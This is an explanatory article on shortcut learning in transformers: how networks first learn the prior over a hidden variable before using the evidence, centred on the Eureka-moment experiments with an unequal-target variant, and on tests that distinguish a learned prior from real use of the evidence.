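# Transformers that learn the prior before the evidence: shortcut learning when class probabilities are unequal

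## Tasks with a hidden variable, priors and evidence

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models and many image classifiers, often learn a task in stages. The stages are easiest to see in classification tasks where one part of the input determines which other part holds the answer. On such a task, a transformer tends to learn early how often each part holds the answer. It then relies on that frequency, sometimes for a long time, before it learns to use the part of the input that shows where the answer is, and in some training runs it never learns to do so. The frequency is a prior, a probability that holds before seeing the particular input, and relying on it is a form of shortcut learning. The shortcut works best when the probabilities are unequal. If one of two parts holds the answer 80% of the time, always choosing that part is right 80% of the time, compared with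 50% when both are equally likely.

As a small example, suppose each card in a stack shows two pieces of clothing, one on the left and one on the right, and a coloured dot. A network receives the whole card and has to name the left garment if the dot is red and the right one if it is blue. Its only feedback in training is the correct name ("shoe", say). It is not told that the dot matters, or that the task involves choosing between left and right.

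Write x for the card, y for the name and z for left or right. Here z is a hidden variable (or latent variable): it decides the answer, but no training label ever mentions it. The dot is the evidence, the part of the input from which z can be worked out. The probability of an answer then splits into two factors:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x,z) · p(z|x)

The bar means "given", and the sum runs over the possible values of z. The factor p(y|x,z) covers the naming step, for example the probability of "shoe" given the card and given that the left picture counts. The factor p(z|x) covers the finding step, for example the probability that the left picture counts given the card. On a card with a shoe on the left, a bag on the right and a red dot, p(left|x) is 1 and p(right|x) is 0, so only the left term contributes to the sum and the answer is "shoe" with certainty.

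The prior p(z) does not depend on the card. The prior probability p(left) is the share of all cards on which the left picture counts, so if 80% of the dots are red, p(left) = 0.8. We write q for this probability of the more frequent value. A network that uses p(z) instead of p(z|x) gives "shoe" a probability of 0.8 and "bag" 0.2 on that card, whether the dot is red or blue.

The formula is older than the work on stalled transformers. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention*, used it for machine translation, where z is the position of the source word that corresponds to the next translated word, and for answering questions about images. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, used mosaics of five small photographs, one of which shows a car, a plane or a bird, and the label is that photograph's class. The mosaics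 need no separate cue because the right tile can be recognized by its content. Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2024), in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, separated the cue from the content. In their main task, the network must classify one of two clothing pictures, and whether two handwritten digits match determines which one. They write the task as p(y|x,z) · p(z|x), with no sum over z, which is valid because the digits fully determine z. The network is trained only on the final class and is never given z.

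The factorisation describes the task and does not require a network to learn the factors separately or in any particular order. Experiments are needed to find out how a network learns the task.

### Loss and top choice

A classifier outputs a probability for each possible answer. These probabilities are usually graded with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. If a network gives "shoe" 0.8 and "bag" 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 when "shoe" is correct and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 when "bag" is correct. (With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.) The loss is zero when the correct answer has probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training averages the loss over many examples and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in small steps to reduce the average.

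That average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the true frequencies. On cards with a shoe on the left and a bag on the right, a network that ignores the dot has an average loss of 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50 if it answers 0.8 and 0.2, 0.69 if it splits its probability evenly, and 0.93 if it puts 0.99 on the shoe. The lowest possible average loss is 0.50 without the dot and zero with it, because the whole card determines the answer. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) uses the term excess risk for the difference between a network's expected loss and the lowest expected loss possible with the full input, so here the entire 0.50 is excess risk.

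A network's top choice is the answer it gives the highest probability, and accuracy depends only on that choice. With two candidates, a network that gives the shoe a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 have the same accuracy but very different losses. In the experiments, a network whose top choice is always the left picture may therefore seem certain of the left even if its probabilities are 0.8 for the left and 0.2 for the right.

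### Three solutions that leave the evidence out

Suppose ten kinds of garment appear equally often in both positions, independently of each other and of the dot, and 80% of the dots are red. A network can lower its loss in at least three ways without using the dot.

The crudest prior is the label prior, p(y), which gives the same output for every card, equal to the label frequencies. With ten equally common labels, each gets 0.1. Rubruck and Bauer (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that early in training, networks pass through a phase in which their outputs mirror the label frequencies and don't depend on the input.

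The next solution uses the latent prior, p(z). The network always reads the left picture, because that picture counts more often. Its output now changes from card to card, so it has to recognise clothing. It has learned to name the item in a picture but not to find which picture counts.

The partial conditional uses everything except the evidence. The network uses both pictures and spreads its probability over the answers they leave open, 0.8 on the left garment and 0.2 on the right one. Sahasrabudhe built a task that isolates this solution. Each six-character string goes with K different four-character answers, and a two-character selector determines which one is correct. (Sahasrabudhe uses z for the selector itself, but in this report's terms the selector is evidence, because the network receives it as input.) A network that uses the string but ignores the selector can do no better than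 assign probability 1/K to each candidate, which gives a loss of ln K, or about 3.0 nats for K = 20. Small transformers reached that loss within a few hundred training steps and stayed there for thousands. The ratio of the measured plateau loss to ln K was 1.01 ± 0.02 for values of K from 3 to 36. Most of these are single runs, but such a close match over so many values of K is unlikely to be due to chance.

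For the cards, the cost of each solution follows from the set-up by simple arithmetic:

| Solution | What the network uses | Accuracy | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label prior | nothing on the card | 10% | 2.30 |
| Latent prior | left picture | 82% | 0.87 |
| Partial conditional | both pictures | 82% | 0.45 |
| Full solution | both pictures and the dot | 100% | 0 |

Accuracy is 82% rather than 80% because the two pictures show the same kind of garment on a tenth of the cards, so reading the wrong one still gives the right answer. The latent-prior row assumes a network with calibrated probabilities, 0.82 on the left garment and 0.02 on each of the other nine. The latent prior and the partial conditional both have the left garment as their top choice, but their losses differ by a factor of almost two. An accuracy curve stuck at 82% therefore doesn't show which of them a network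 has learned.

In tasks of this kind, saying that a transformer "picks the most frequent class" usually means that it picks the most frequent value of z. It picks the position that is most often right and names whatever garment is there. The phrase is often misread as referring to the label prior, which would mean giving the same output for every input. On the cards, every garment is equally common as a label, whatever the share of red dots, so there is no most frequent output label.

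### Attention, softmax and temperature

A transformer cuts its input into pieces called tokens (fragments of words, or small patches of an image) and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers. Most of its computation handles each token on its own. Information moves between tokens through attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made the basis of the whole design. From each token the network computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query with the key of every token, which gives one score per token, and converts the scores into weights. The update is the weighted average of the values:

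Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / τ) V

Softmax converts the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. The temperature τ sets how sharply the weights favour the highest score. Two tokens with scores 2 and 0 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12 at τ = 1, 0.98 and 0.02 at τ = 0.5, and 0.62 and 0.38 at τ = 4. Vaswani and colleagues set τ to the square root of the length of the key vectors because they worried that long vectors produce large scores, which push softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny. A gradient measures how much the loss changes when a parameter of the network changes, so tiny gradients slow learning.

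To solve the card task in full, a transformer must put most of its attention on the left picture when the dot is red and on the right picture when it is blue. Using only the latent prior is much simpler, because the transformer can attend to the left picture whatever the dot's color.

Attention weights are not the same as p(z|x), although reading them that way is sometimes roughly right. The sum over z classifies each part separately and averages the answers, while ordinary ("soft") attention averages the parts and then classifies the blend. Deng and colleagues point out that the results agree when all the weight is on one part but can differ widely otherwise. In their mosaic experiments, Vashisht and Ramaswamy used convolutional networks with an attention step, not full transformers. These networks often gave confident class predictions even though their attention weights did not single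 out one tile. A confident prediction is therefore weak evidence that a network has found z.

### Is the prior a shortcut?

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of shortcut learning. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that succeeds on ordinary test data, drawn from the same source as the training data, but fails on data that differ systematically. In the paper's toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons, but all the training stars are in the top right or bottom left of the image and all the moons are in the other two corners. The network learns the location, so it does very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes are moved.

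Guessing from the prior on the cards is only partly a shortcut. Like other shortcuts, it would fail badly when the data changes, here to a stack with mostly blue dots. But it also gets 18% of the ordinary cards wrong, so it can't be mistaken for a solution as the location rule can.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) is a better fit. It distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A shortcut is the feature with more availability and less predictivity. Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data with two features and made the less predictive one larger in scale. When the difference in scale was large enough, networks relied on it over a feature that was right 90% of the time. Linear models showed little of this bias,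 and in nonlinear networks it grew with depth. The left picture on the cards is also a less predictive feature, since it is right 82% of the time while the full solution is always right. The analogy is imperfect because both of Hermann and colleagues' features carry information about the label by themselves, whereas the dot's color does nothing to narrow down the garment until the network combines it with the pictures.

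"Shortcut" has no agreed formal definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, sort existing usage into three groups: features that fail when the data shift, features whose link to the label is not causal, and features that small adversarial changes can break. They find that in all three, a shortcut is easy to learn, and a network that learns only the shortcut has not solved the task. A network that learns only the prior has certainly not solved the task, and transformers learn the prior before the evidence, which suggests that the prior is easy to learn. "Prior shortcut" is therefore a fair name for predicting from p(z) or p(y) instead of working out the answer from the evidence.

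### Plateaus, and the difference from grokking

A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss barely falls before a later drop. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied plateaus in small transformers trained on arithmetic tasks and found that the networks had often already solved the easy part of the task. In one task, the first output is a copy of the first input, and the later outputs are sums of neighbouring inputs. The network learns to copy early but gets the sums wrong until the loss suddenly falls. The two priors and the partial conditional are similar partial solutions for tasks with a hidden variable.

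Late, sudden improvement also brings to mind grokking, which Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, define as generalization that emerges only after a model has already reached high training accuracy. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered it in small transformers trained to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. With half of the table as training data, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy on that half in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved for the first 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up.

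In the tasks with a hidden variable, training accuracy is stuck along with accuracy on new examples. A network that relies on the latent prior names 82% of the training cards correctly and about 82% of new ones. When it learns to use the evidence, both figures jump together. Hoffmann and colleagues draw this contrast with grokking and call the joint jump a Eureka-moment. Sahasrabudhe likewise distinguishes a move from marginal to conditional prediction from a move from memorization to generalization. The training accuracy before the jump is usually enough to tell the two phenomena apart.

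The early solutions also differ in whether they work on new data. In the simplified model that Gning and Dohmatob analyse, a network first fits its training labels with the help of noise that happens to match them, and this noise is useless on new data. The latent prior is a real regularity, since the left picture is also the one that counts on 80% of new cards. In Power and colleagues' tables, a larger training set brought the training and test curves closer together, but more cards from the same stack would only confirm the prior.

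## The experiment that made one target more likely

Hoffmann and colleagues spent most of their paper on a task in which both values of the hidden variable were equally common. In a short appendix, they made one value more common and looked at where training stalled. That small test is the main direct evidence that a stuck transformer has learned p(z), but it can only be understood by comparing it with the balanced task.

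The researchers built artificial images because the effect they were looking for would have been hard to see in real data. They had observed plateaus followed by sudden drops in the training loss of RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. They suspected that such a model first learns how common each word is and only later learns to use the context. But in ordinary text nobody knows which sub-tasks a network has to solve, or how many there are. Many examples also need only one step, which masks progress on the rest. In the artificial images, the researchers knew the hidden variable, the evidence for it and the position of both.

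### Four quadrants and a matching rule

Each image is a square of four smaller pictures. The top-left and bottom-right quadrants hold the indicators, which are handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, each a 1 or a 2. The top-right and bottom-left quadrants hold the targets, which are randomly chosen pictures of clothing from *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, 2017). That collection was intended as a drop-in replacement for MNIST and has 70,000 small greyscale pictures, 7,000 in each of ten categories.

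The label is the garment at the top right if the two digits match, and the garment at the bottom left if they differ. For example, an image with two 1s, a sandal at the top right and a coat at the bottom left has the label "sandal". Changing either digit to a 2 changes the label to "coat".

Here z depends on whether the two digits match, unlike in the earlier card example, where the colour of one dot determined it. When 1s and 2s are equally common and independent, a 1 in the top-left corner is part of a matching pair half the time, so a network that looks at only one digit learns nothing about z. Each digit is also randomly coloured red or blue, which is irrelevant to the answer.

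Hoffmann and colleagues call comparing the digits "task 1" and naming the garment "task 2". Only task 2 gets feedback, so a network has to learn that the digits matter from its frequent errors in naming the garment.

The network is a small vision transformer (ViT), whose tokens are 4-by-4-pixel patches of an image. It has seven layers, each with four attention heads, which are copies of the attention step with their own weights. The key vectors in each head have 64 numbers, so the default temperature τ is √64 = 8. Training lasts 300 epochs, or passes through the training data, with 512 images per step.

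### Counting Eureka-moments

The researchers detected Eureka-moments automatically, using a threshold of 70% accuracy on validation images, which the network does not see in training. They chose 70% because a network that names garments well but ignores the digits can't reach that accuracy in the balanced task. In the first version of the paper, from 2023, Hoffmann and colleagues put such a network's accuracy at about 50%.

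The Eureka-ratio is the share of runs that have a Eureka-moment. The runs differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and other random choices. The average Eureka-epoch is the average time at which the moment comes in the runs that have one. The paper's main accuracy figure also leaves out the failed runs. A method that works once in ten tries can therefore show a high accuracy and an early Eureka-epoch, so Hoffmann and colleagues insist on reading both numbers together with the Eureka-ratio.

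### The balanced baseline

With both targets equally likely, the transformer had a Eureka-moment in 7 of 10 runs, at epoch 207 on average. The successful runs ended at 89.5% accuracy. The other three did not pass the threshold within 300 epochs.

The average of 207 epochs understates the typical wait because it leaves out the three failed runs. If those runs had succeeded at epoch 300, the average over all ten would have been 235, so the true average must be higher. The success rate is also uncertain with only ten runs. For 7 successes out of 10, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 93%.

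The 7 out of 10 result also came from a favourable learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the training steps are and how they shrink over time. The researchers tried nine schedules with four seeds each and kept the best one for each type of network. Across all nine schedules, the plain transformer succeeded in only 4 of 36 runs.

For comparison, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a nine-layer ResNet with about as many parameters as the transformer. A ResNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image and has no attention step. The ResNet succeeded in all 10 runs, at epoch 3. The images therefore contain enough information, and the final label gives enough feedback, to learn the matching rule almost at once, so the transformer's difficulty must come from how it learns.

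The ResNet's reported final accuracy of 99.4% is suspicious. The same type of network reached 91.3% in a variant of the task with the same kinds of clothing pictures, and none of the transformers in the main comparison got much above 90%. An accuracy of 99.4% would be more typical for handwritten digits, so the figure may be an error in the table, but the comparison of epochs doesn't depend on it.

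The plateau doesn't depend on images either. In a simplified version of the task, the input is four numbers, each with eleven possible values. The answer is the third number if exactly one of the first two is even, and the fourth otherwise. A single-layer transformer had a Eureka-moment in 3 of 5 runs.

### Why equal probabilities hide the prior

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret the plateau as a stage at which the transformer has learned p(z) and ignores the evidence. The balanced task can't confirm this because p(z) is 0.5 for each target, so a network that has learned this prior can behave identically to one that has learned nothing about z.

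A short calculation, which is not in the paper, makes the problem concrete. Suppose a network recognises 90% of garments, roughly the accuracy of the successful runs, and always reads the top-right picture. With probability q that picture counts, and the network is right 90% of the time. With probability 1 − q the other picture counts. The network's answer then has no connection to the correct one and agrees with it by luck one time in ten, because the ten kinds of garment are equally common. Altogether,

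accuracy = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

which is 0.50 at q = 0.5. The same reasoning can be checked against a number that the paper does give. For the task with four numbers, where recognition is perfect and a lucky guess succeeds one time in eleven, it gives 0.5 + 0.5/11 = 6/11, exactly the level that Hoffmann and colleagues mark as chance.

The table applies the calculation to other strategies, with q as the probability that the top-right picture counts:

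| What the network does | Accuracy at q = 0.5 | Accuracy at q = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| gives the same label to every image | 10% | 10% |
| reads either picture at random, equally often | 50% | 50% |
| always reads the bottom-left picture | 50% | 38% |
| always reads the top-right picture | 50% | 62% |
| compares the digits | 90% | 90% |

Three strategies give 50% accuracy in the balanced column, so the accuracy curve can't show whether a network always reads the same position. Sorting the validation images by whether the digits match would show this, since a network that always reads the top right does well on matching pairs and badly on the others. But always reading one position wouldn't be evidence that the network had learned a frequency, because when both positions are equally good, the initial weights could determine which one it uses.

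### One target at 65%

In the appendix, Hoffmann and colleagues changed only the probability that the top-right picture is the correct target, raising it from 0.5 to 0.65. They reasoned that if the transformer learns p(z), it should now pick the target that is more often correct. They infer that it did so at first, because validation accuracy levelled off higher than in the balanced task. The 2023 version already included this test, with the same probability and conclusion.

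By the formula above, the plateau should rise from 50% to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 62%. Better recognition of clothing could not explain so large a change, because even a network that classified every garment correctly could reach only 55% in the balanced task without using the digits. Hoffmann and colleagues also give 55% as the top of their range for picking a target at random. Chance variation in the validation images would matter little, since with 10,000 images the standard error of an accuracy near 62% is about half a percentage point.

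As with the cards, changing q leaves the labels equally common, so a network that had learned only the label prior p(y) would be right 10% of the time in both versions of the task. The higher plateau must therefore come from p(z), which is how often each *position* is correct. This is the main strength of the design, because in many real datasets a skew in the hidden variable would also skew the labels, making the two explanations hard to separate.

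The conclusion that the network *always* picks the likelier target needs a plateau near 62% accuracy. A network that read the top-right picture on 65% of images and the bottom-left one on the rest, regardless of the digits, would read the correct picture 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of the time and reach an accuracy of 53.6%. That would also be higher than in the balanced task, but the network would be copying the frequencies without always picking the likelier target. The text and caption report a higher plateau but give no number for it.

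The appendix also doesn't specify how the images were unbalanced, only the resulting probability. Under the matching rule, the top-right target is correct 65% of the time if 65% of the images show matching digits. The cleanest way to do this is to draw matching pairs more often while keeping 1s and 2s equally common, so that a single digit still adds nothing to the prior. Making 1s more common would also produce more matches, but a single digit would then give partial information about the answer. If the digits were independent, 77% of them would have to be 1s, and a network that looked at just one digit could find the right target 77% of the time. If the researchers used the cleaner method, as seems likely, the plateau reflects the prior alone.

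The formula also shows when the 70% threshold becomes unreliable. At q = 0.75 the shortcut's accuracy is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 70%, so the detector would record a Eureka-moment for a network that had never used the digits. With perfect recognition this would happen at q = 2/3. The value of 0.65 is just low enough to avoid the problem, since the shortcut then reaches 62%, or 68.5% with perfect recognition. For more unequal probabilities the threshold would have to be higher, and the gap between the shortcut and the full solution would be smaller. At q = 0.9, always reading the more likely picture gives 82%, only eight points below the full solution.

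### Equal accuracy, different loss

As with the cards, a plateau at the predicted height could come from either a network that reads only one picture or one that reads both and gives the garments probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35.

Suppose for simplicity that both networks recognise clothing perfectly. For the image with the sandal at the top right and the coat at the bottom left, the network that reads both pictures gives "sandal" 0.65 and "coat" 0.35. The network that reads only the top right has no information about the coat, so its best output is 0.685 for "sandal" and 0.035 for each of the nine other garments. Both give the sandal the highest probability. If the digits differ and the coat is correct, the loss is −ln 0.35 = 1.05 nats for the first network and −ln 0.035 = 3.35 nats for the second.

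When the garments differ, as they do on 90% of images, the lowest possible loss without using the digits is the entropy of the prior, H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). When the garments are the same, the answer is certain, so the lowest possible loss is zero. The lowest average loss for a network that ignores the digits is therefore 0.9 H(q).

| Solution that ignores the digits | Accuracy, q = 0.5 | Loss, q = 0.5 | Accuracy, q = 0.65 | Loss, q = 0.65 |
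|---|---|---|---|---|
| reads only the top-right picture | 55% | 1.677 | 68.5% | 1.315 |
| reads both and follows the prior | 55% | 0.624 | 68.5% | 0.583 |

Accuracies are higher than in the previous table because recognition is perfect here. For a network that reads both pictures, moving q from 0.5 to 0.65 lowers the loss by only 0.04 nats but raises accuracy by 13.5 points. For a network that reads a single picture, the loss falls by 0.36 nats. Accuracy is therefore the better measure for detecting whether a prior has any effect.

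Hoffmann and colleagues show validation accuracy for the unequal task, but this doesn't establish which of the two solutions the transformer had found. The balanced task provides weak evidence. There, a transformer that had no Eureka-moment attended to the two clothing pictures and not to the digits, which fits a network that reads both pictures. However, a network can attend to a picture without making much use of it in the output.

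Later experiments have identified such partial solutions more precisely. The plateau that Sahasrabudhe measured at ln K would be at ln 2 = 0.693 with two candidates. The floor in the balanced image task is one tenth lower only because the two garments are sometimes the same. Sahasrabudhe's candidates are equally likely, so that experiment, like the balanced image task, can't reveal a learned preference for the likelier one. *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025) measures accuracy on separate skills in a task about sequences of potions, and finds that transformers first narrow down the possible outcomes and then learn the exact one. In multi-digit addition, Gopalani and Hu found that a network on the plateau could often predict the final carry while still failing at harder parts of the sum. These results make it more plausible that a stuck network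 has learned something useful, but none of the experiments repeats the change from 0.5 to 0.65.

### Limits of the test

The evidence that the network learned p(z) in this experiment comes from one value of q, one task and one figure. The text gives neither the number of runs nor the height of the plateau. The instructions with Hoffmann and colleagues' code include commands for training three versions of the network on the main task, but none for the unequal case.

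A single run with a plateau near 62% would show that a transformer can settle on the likelier target, but not that the unequal frequencies caused this. If the initial weights decided which picture a network reads, about half the runs would read the top-right one and stall at 62%, and the rest would stall at 38%. Several runs that all stalled at 62% would make that explanation very unlikely.

They would still not rule out a built-in preference for the top-right picture, which would not show in the balanced task but would produce the same higher plateau at q = 0.65 without any learning of frequencies. The obvious control is to make the bottom-left picture correct 65% of the time and see whether the network switches, but the appendix doesn't include it. A learned prior remains the more natural explanation, since favouring a target lowers the training loss only if that target is likelier. Testing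 several values of q would also help, because the formula predicts that plateau accuracy rises linearly, by eight points for every 0.1 added to q.

The text also gives no Eureka-ratio or Eureka-epoch for the unequal task. Hoffmann and colleagues write that transformers sometimes fail to unlearn the prior, and the three failed runs in the balanced baseline fit that description. But without these measurements at q = 0.65, the experiment can't show whether a more useful shortcut keeps more networks stuck or keeps them stuck longer.

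## Tests that separate a learned prior from the use of evidence

The plateau at q = 0.65 is evidence that transformers stall at a higher accuracy in training when one target becomes more likely. It is weaker evidence about any one trained network, which might use the digits a little, or only on some images. A linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a network's internal vectors) can't settle this, because it can show that information is present but not that the network uses it. More direct tests change the inputs and compare the outputs, though each can mislead in its own way.

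### Changing the prior

Changing the prior works best when the new plateau can be calculated in advance, as with the formula 0.1 + 0.8q for a network that always reads the likelier picture. A match at a single value of q is weak evidence, because a network that followed the digits on 30% of the images and chose a picture at random on the rest would also reach the 62% predicted for q = 0.65 (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62).

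A version that takes less compute keeps the trained network and changes only the mix of test images. If the top-right picture is the one that counts in 35% of the test images instead of 65%, the accuracy of a network that always reads that picture falls from 62% to 38%, while the accuracy of a network that compares the digits stays at 90%.

Researchers in visual question answering have long used such a test. In their VQA-CP dataset, the common answers to a given type of question differ between the training and test data. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) found that researchers had designed almost all published methods evaluated on VQA-CP specifically for its test set, which defeated the dataset's purpose. The same thing could happen in the image task. A method that simply reversed the training prior would always read the bottom-left picture and score 62% on the changed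 test images without using the digits. Testing on both mixes would expose this, because the method would score only 38% on the original mix.

### Four policies compared

The table gives the calculated scores of four policies at q = 0.65, again assuming 90% recognition and ten equally common garments. For the last column, each image keeps its own label but receives the pair of digits from another, randomly chosen image.

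| Policy | Top right counts (65% of images) | Bottom left counts (35%) | All images | All images, digits shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant label | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Always the likelier target | 90% | 10% | 62% | 62% |
| Random target | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Full rule | 90% | 90% | 90% | 54% |

Only the full rule loses accuracy when the digits are shuffled. Its accuracy stays above 10% because the shuffled digits still indicate the correct picture 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²).

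The simplest way to recognise a network that always picks the likelier target is to score each value of z separately, because the network gets 90% on one and 10% on the other. Separate scores also help identify the network that follows the digits 30% of the time, which would score 62% on both. Research on shortcuts has standard names for such scores. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where a method does worst, and unbiased accuracy, which is the accuracy on a balanced test set. Always picking the likelier target gives a worst-group accuracy of 10% and, with both values of z equally common, an unbiased accuracy of 50%, twelve points below its ordinary score.

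The random-target and constant-label policies score equally on the two groups without using the evidence, so the level of the scores matters as well as the difference between them. Splitting the groups further by garment would identify the constant-label policy, which would be right on every image with its label and wrong on all the others.

A network that has learned the full rule can also score lower in one group, for example if it recognises clothing less well at the bottom left. Real datasets have more differences of this kind, and worst-group scores on them are hard to compare. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that the method with the best worst-group accuracy on one popular image dataset, Waterbirds, was the second-worst on another, NICO++.

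### The selector-shuffle gap

Sahasrabudhe uses shuffling to follow the use of evidence during training. At each evaluation, the network processes the same batch of examples twice, once unchanged and once with the selectors randomly permuted among the examples. Each selector still occurs as often as before, but most now accompany the wrong string. The selector-shuffle gap is the resulting difference in loss:

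gap = loss with shuffled selectors − loss with the true selectors

The labels are the same both times. If the network ignores the selector, its output for each example does not change either, so the two losses are equal and the gap is exactly zero, whether the network has learned the label prior, the latent prior or the partial conditional. Sahasrabudhe dates the first use of the selector to the point where the gap exceeds 0.1 nats for three evaluations in a row. In those runs, this happened well before the loss collapsed.

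Shuffling the evidence keeps its frequencies intact, whereas blanking it out would give the network an input that never appeared in training. In the image task, the two digits would have to move together, because shuffling the two corners separately would change the prior as well as break the link to the label. If 1s and 2s are equally common, the digits would then match on only 50% of the images instead of 65%.

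Measuring the gap in loss rather than accuracy makes the test more sensitive. Suppose a network recognises clothing perfectly, and on images with two different garments it gives the top-right one a probability of 0.75 when the digits match and 0.55 when they differ. It uses the digits, but its top choice is always the top-right garment, so shuffling leaves its accuracy unchanged while its loss rises from 0.47 to 0.67 nats, a gap of 0.20. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that answer questions about images, where a model's answer can stay the same even when its internal support for it has weakened substantially.

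The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because it depends on how confident the network is as well as on how much it uses the digits. A network that always follows the digits and gives the indicated garment a probability of 0.99 has a gap of 2.1 nats at q = 0.65. If it gives that garment 0.999, the gap rises to 3.1 nats, although its choices are the same. A growing gap late in training may only mean that the network has become more confident.

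Shuffling is most reliable when the evidence is independent of the rest of the input. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) tested shuffling on simulated data with ten features, two of them correlated. Permuting one of the correlated features produces combinations that are rare or absent in the training data, for which the model's output may be arbitrary. Linear models still gave accurate estimates of each feature's importance, but neural networks and random forests could give very misleading ones. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes restricted permutations that keep the altered data close to the original distribution, and proves that they preserve that distribution under certain assumptions about how the features are correlated. The image task avoids the problem because Hoffmann and colleagues sampled digits and clothing separately,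 so any pair of digits can appear with any two garments.

A positive gap also doesn't prove that a network uses the evidence correctly. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), models that accept both images and text rated words for qualities such as concreteness, a task that needs no image. Their ratings were generally less accurate when each word came with another word's photograph than when it came with a blank image or none. The mismatch disrupted the models without removing any evidence they needed. To conclude that a network has learned the full rule, we therefore need a positive gap and high accuracy on both values of z.

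### Test sets that contradict the shortcut

A stricter test uses only examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers on sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label is whether the sum is odd or even, and the shortcut is to check only whether the largest number is odd or even. The sequence 3, 8, 12, 4, 18 has an odd sum but an even largest number, so the shortcut fails. The shortcut agreement rate r is the fraction of examples on which the shortcut gives the correct label. Whatever the rate in training, they tested every network on two separate sets of 2,048 examples, one with r = 1 and one with r = 0.

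A network that guesses scores about 50% on both sets. A network that relies entirely on the shortcut scores 100% on the first set and 0% on the second, so accuracy near zero on the second set suggests a well-learned shortcut rather than a failure to learn. Both sets are necessary because a network that always gave the opposite of the shortcut's answer would score 100% on the second set (r = 0) without computing the sum.

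For the latent prior in the image task, the corresponding test set contains only images in which the less likely picture is the target and the two garments differ. The second condition matters because a network that reads the wrong picture can still give the right answer when the garments are the same. If recognition errors are spread evenly over the other nine garments, a network that always reads the likelier picture is right on only about 1% of these images, compared with 10% if the test set includes pairs of the same garment. A network that follows the full rule still scores 90%.

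A model that passes such a test once may later fail it. In one of Chou and Hoang's configurations, 21 of 30 runs reached 100% on the contradicting set at some point, but 15 of those 21 later returned to the shortcut.

### Edits for rules that always agree

All these tests need examples on which the competing rules give different answers. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) built a task in which two rules agree on every training document. Their results give reason for caution about drawing conclusions from a test on one trained network.

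Each document is a list of coded statements that assign a value to an attribute of an entity, followed by a question about one of them. In words, a document might state three times that Anna lives in Paris, then once that she lives in Rome, then give facts about other people, and finally ask where Anna lives. The correct answer is the latest value, Rome. Because the old value is repeated and the new one appears only once, "take the most recent value" and "take the rarest value" always give the same answer on the training data. The two rules therefore have the same loss, and no test on ordinary documents can distinguish them.

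Liao and Liang separated rarity from recency with a minimal edit. In a document that gave Paris three times and then Rome once, they kept the first statement about Paris and changed the other two to Rome. Paris now appears once and Rome three times, but Rome is still the latest value and therefore correct. The document's length and the answer's position also stay the same. If a network relies on rarity, the edit should raise the probability of Paris relative to Rome. If it favors repeated values, the edit should lower that relative probability. If it relies purely on recency, the relative probability should not change.

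The measure is the sign fraction, the share of edited documents for which the relative probability moves towards the value that is now rarer. A fraction near 1 suggests a rarity rule, and one near 0 suggests that the network favours repeated values. As a control, Liao and Liang made the same edit to statements about an entity the question was not about. The typical effect was at most 0.015 nats, so changing that many words barely affected the answer by itself.

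Even this edit gives the network an input unlike its training data, in which the correct value never appears more than once before the question. Liao and Liang therefore checked how much total probability the network still gave the two competing values. In the worst case the average was only 0.59, which made the size of the effect unreliable. This is one reason they relied mainly on its sign.

The experiment used transformers with 26 million parameters, trained on 25 versions of the task, one for each combination of five repetition counts (3 to 16) and five typical distances between the last update and the question. Each version had three runs with different random seeds, and all 75 runs reached an accuracy of at least 0.999.

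The edit gave very different results for networks that differed only in their seed. In 13 of the 25 versions, the sign fraction varied by more than 0.3 between seeds. In the most extreme version, the three seeds gave 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977. The sampling error from the limited number of test documents was at most 0.025, so the lowest and highest values would each have looked like overwhelming evidence for opposite conclusions. Testing more documents would not have revealed the problem.

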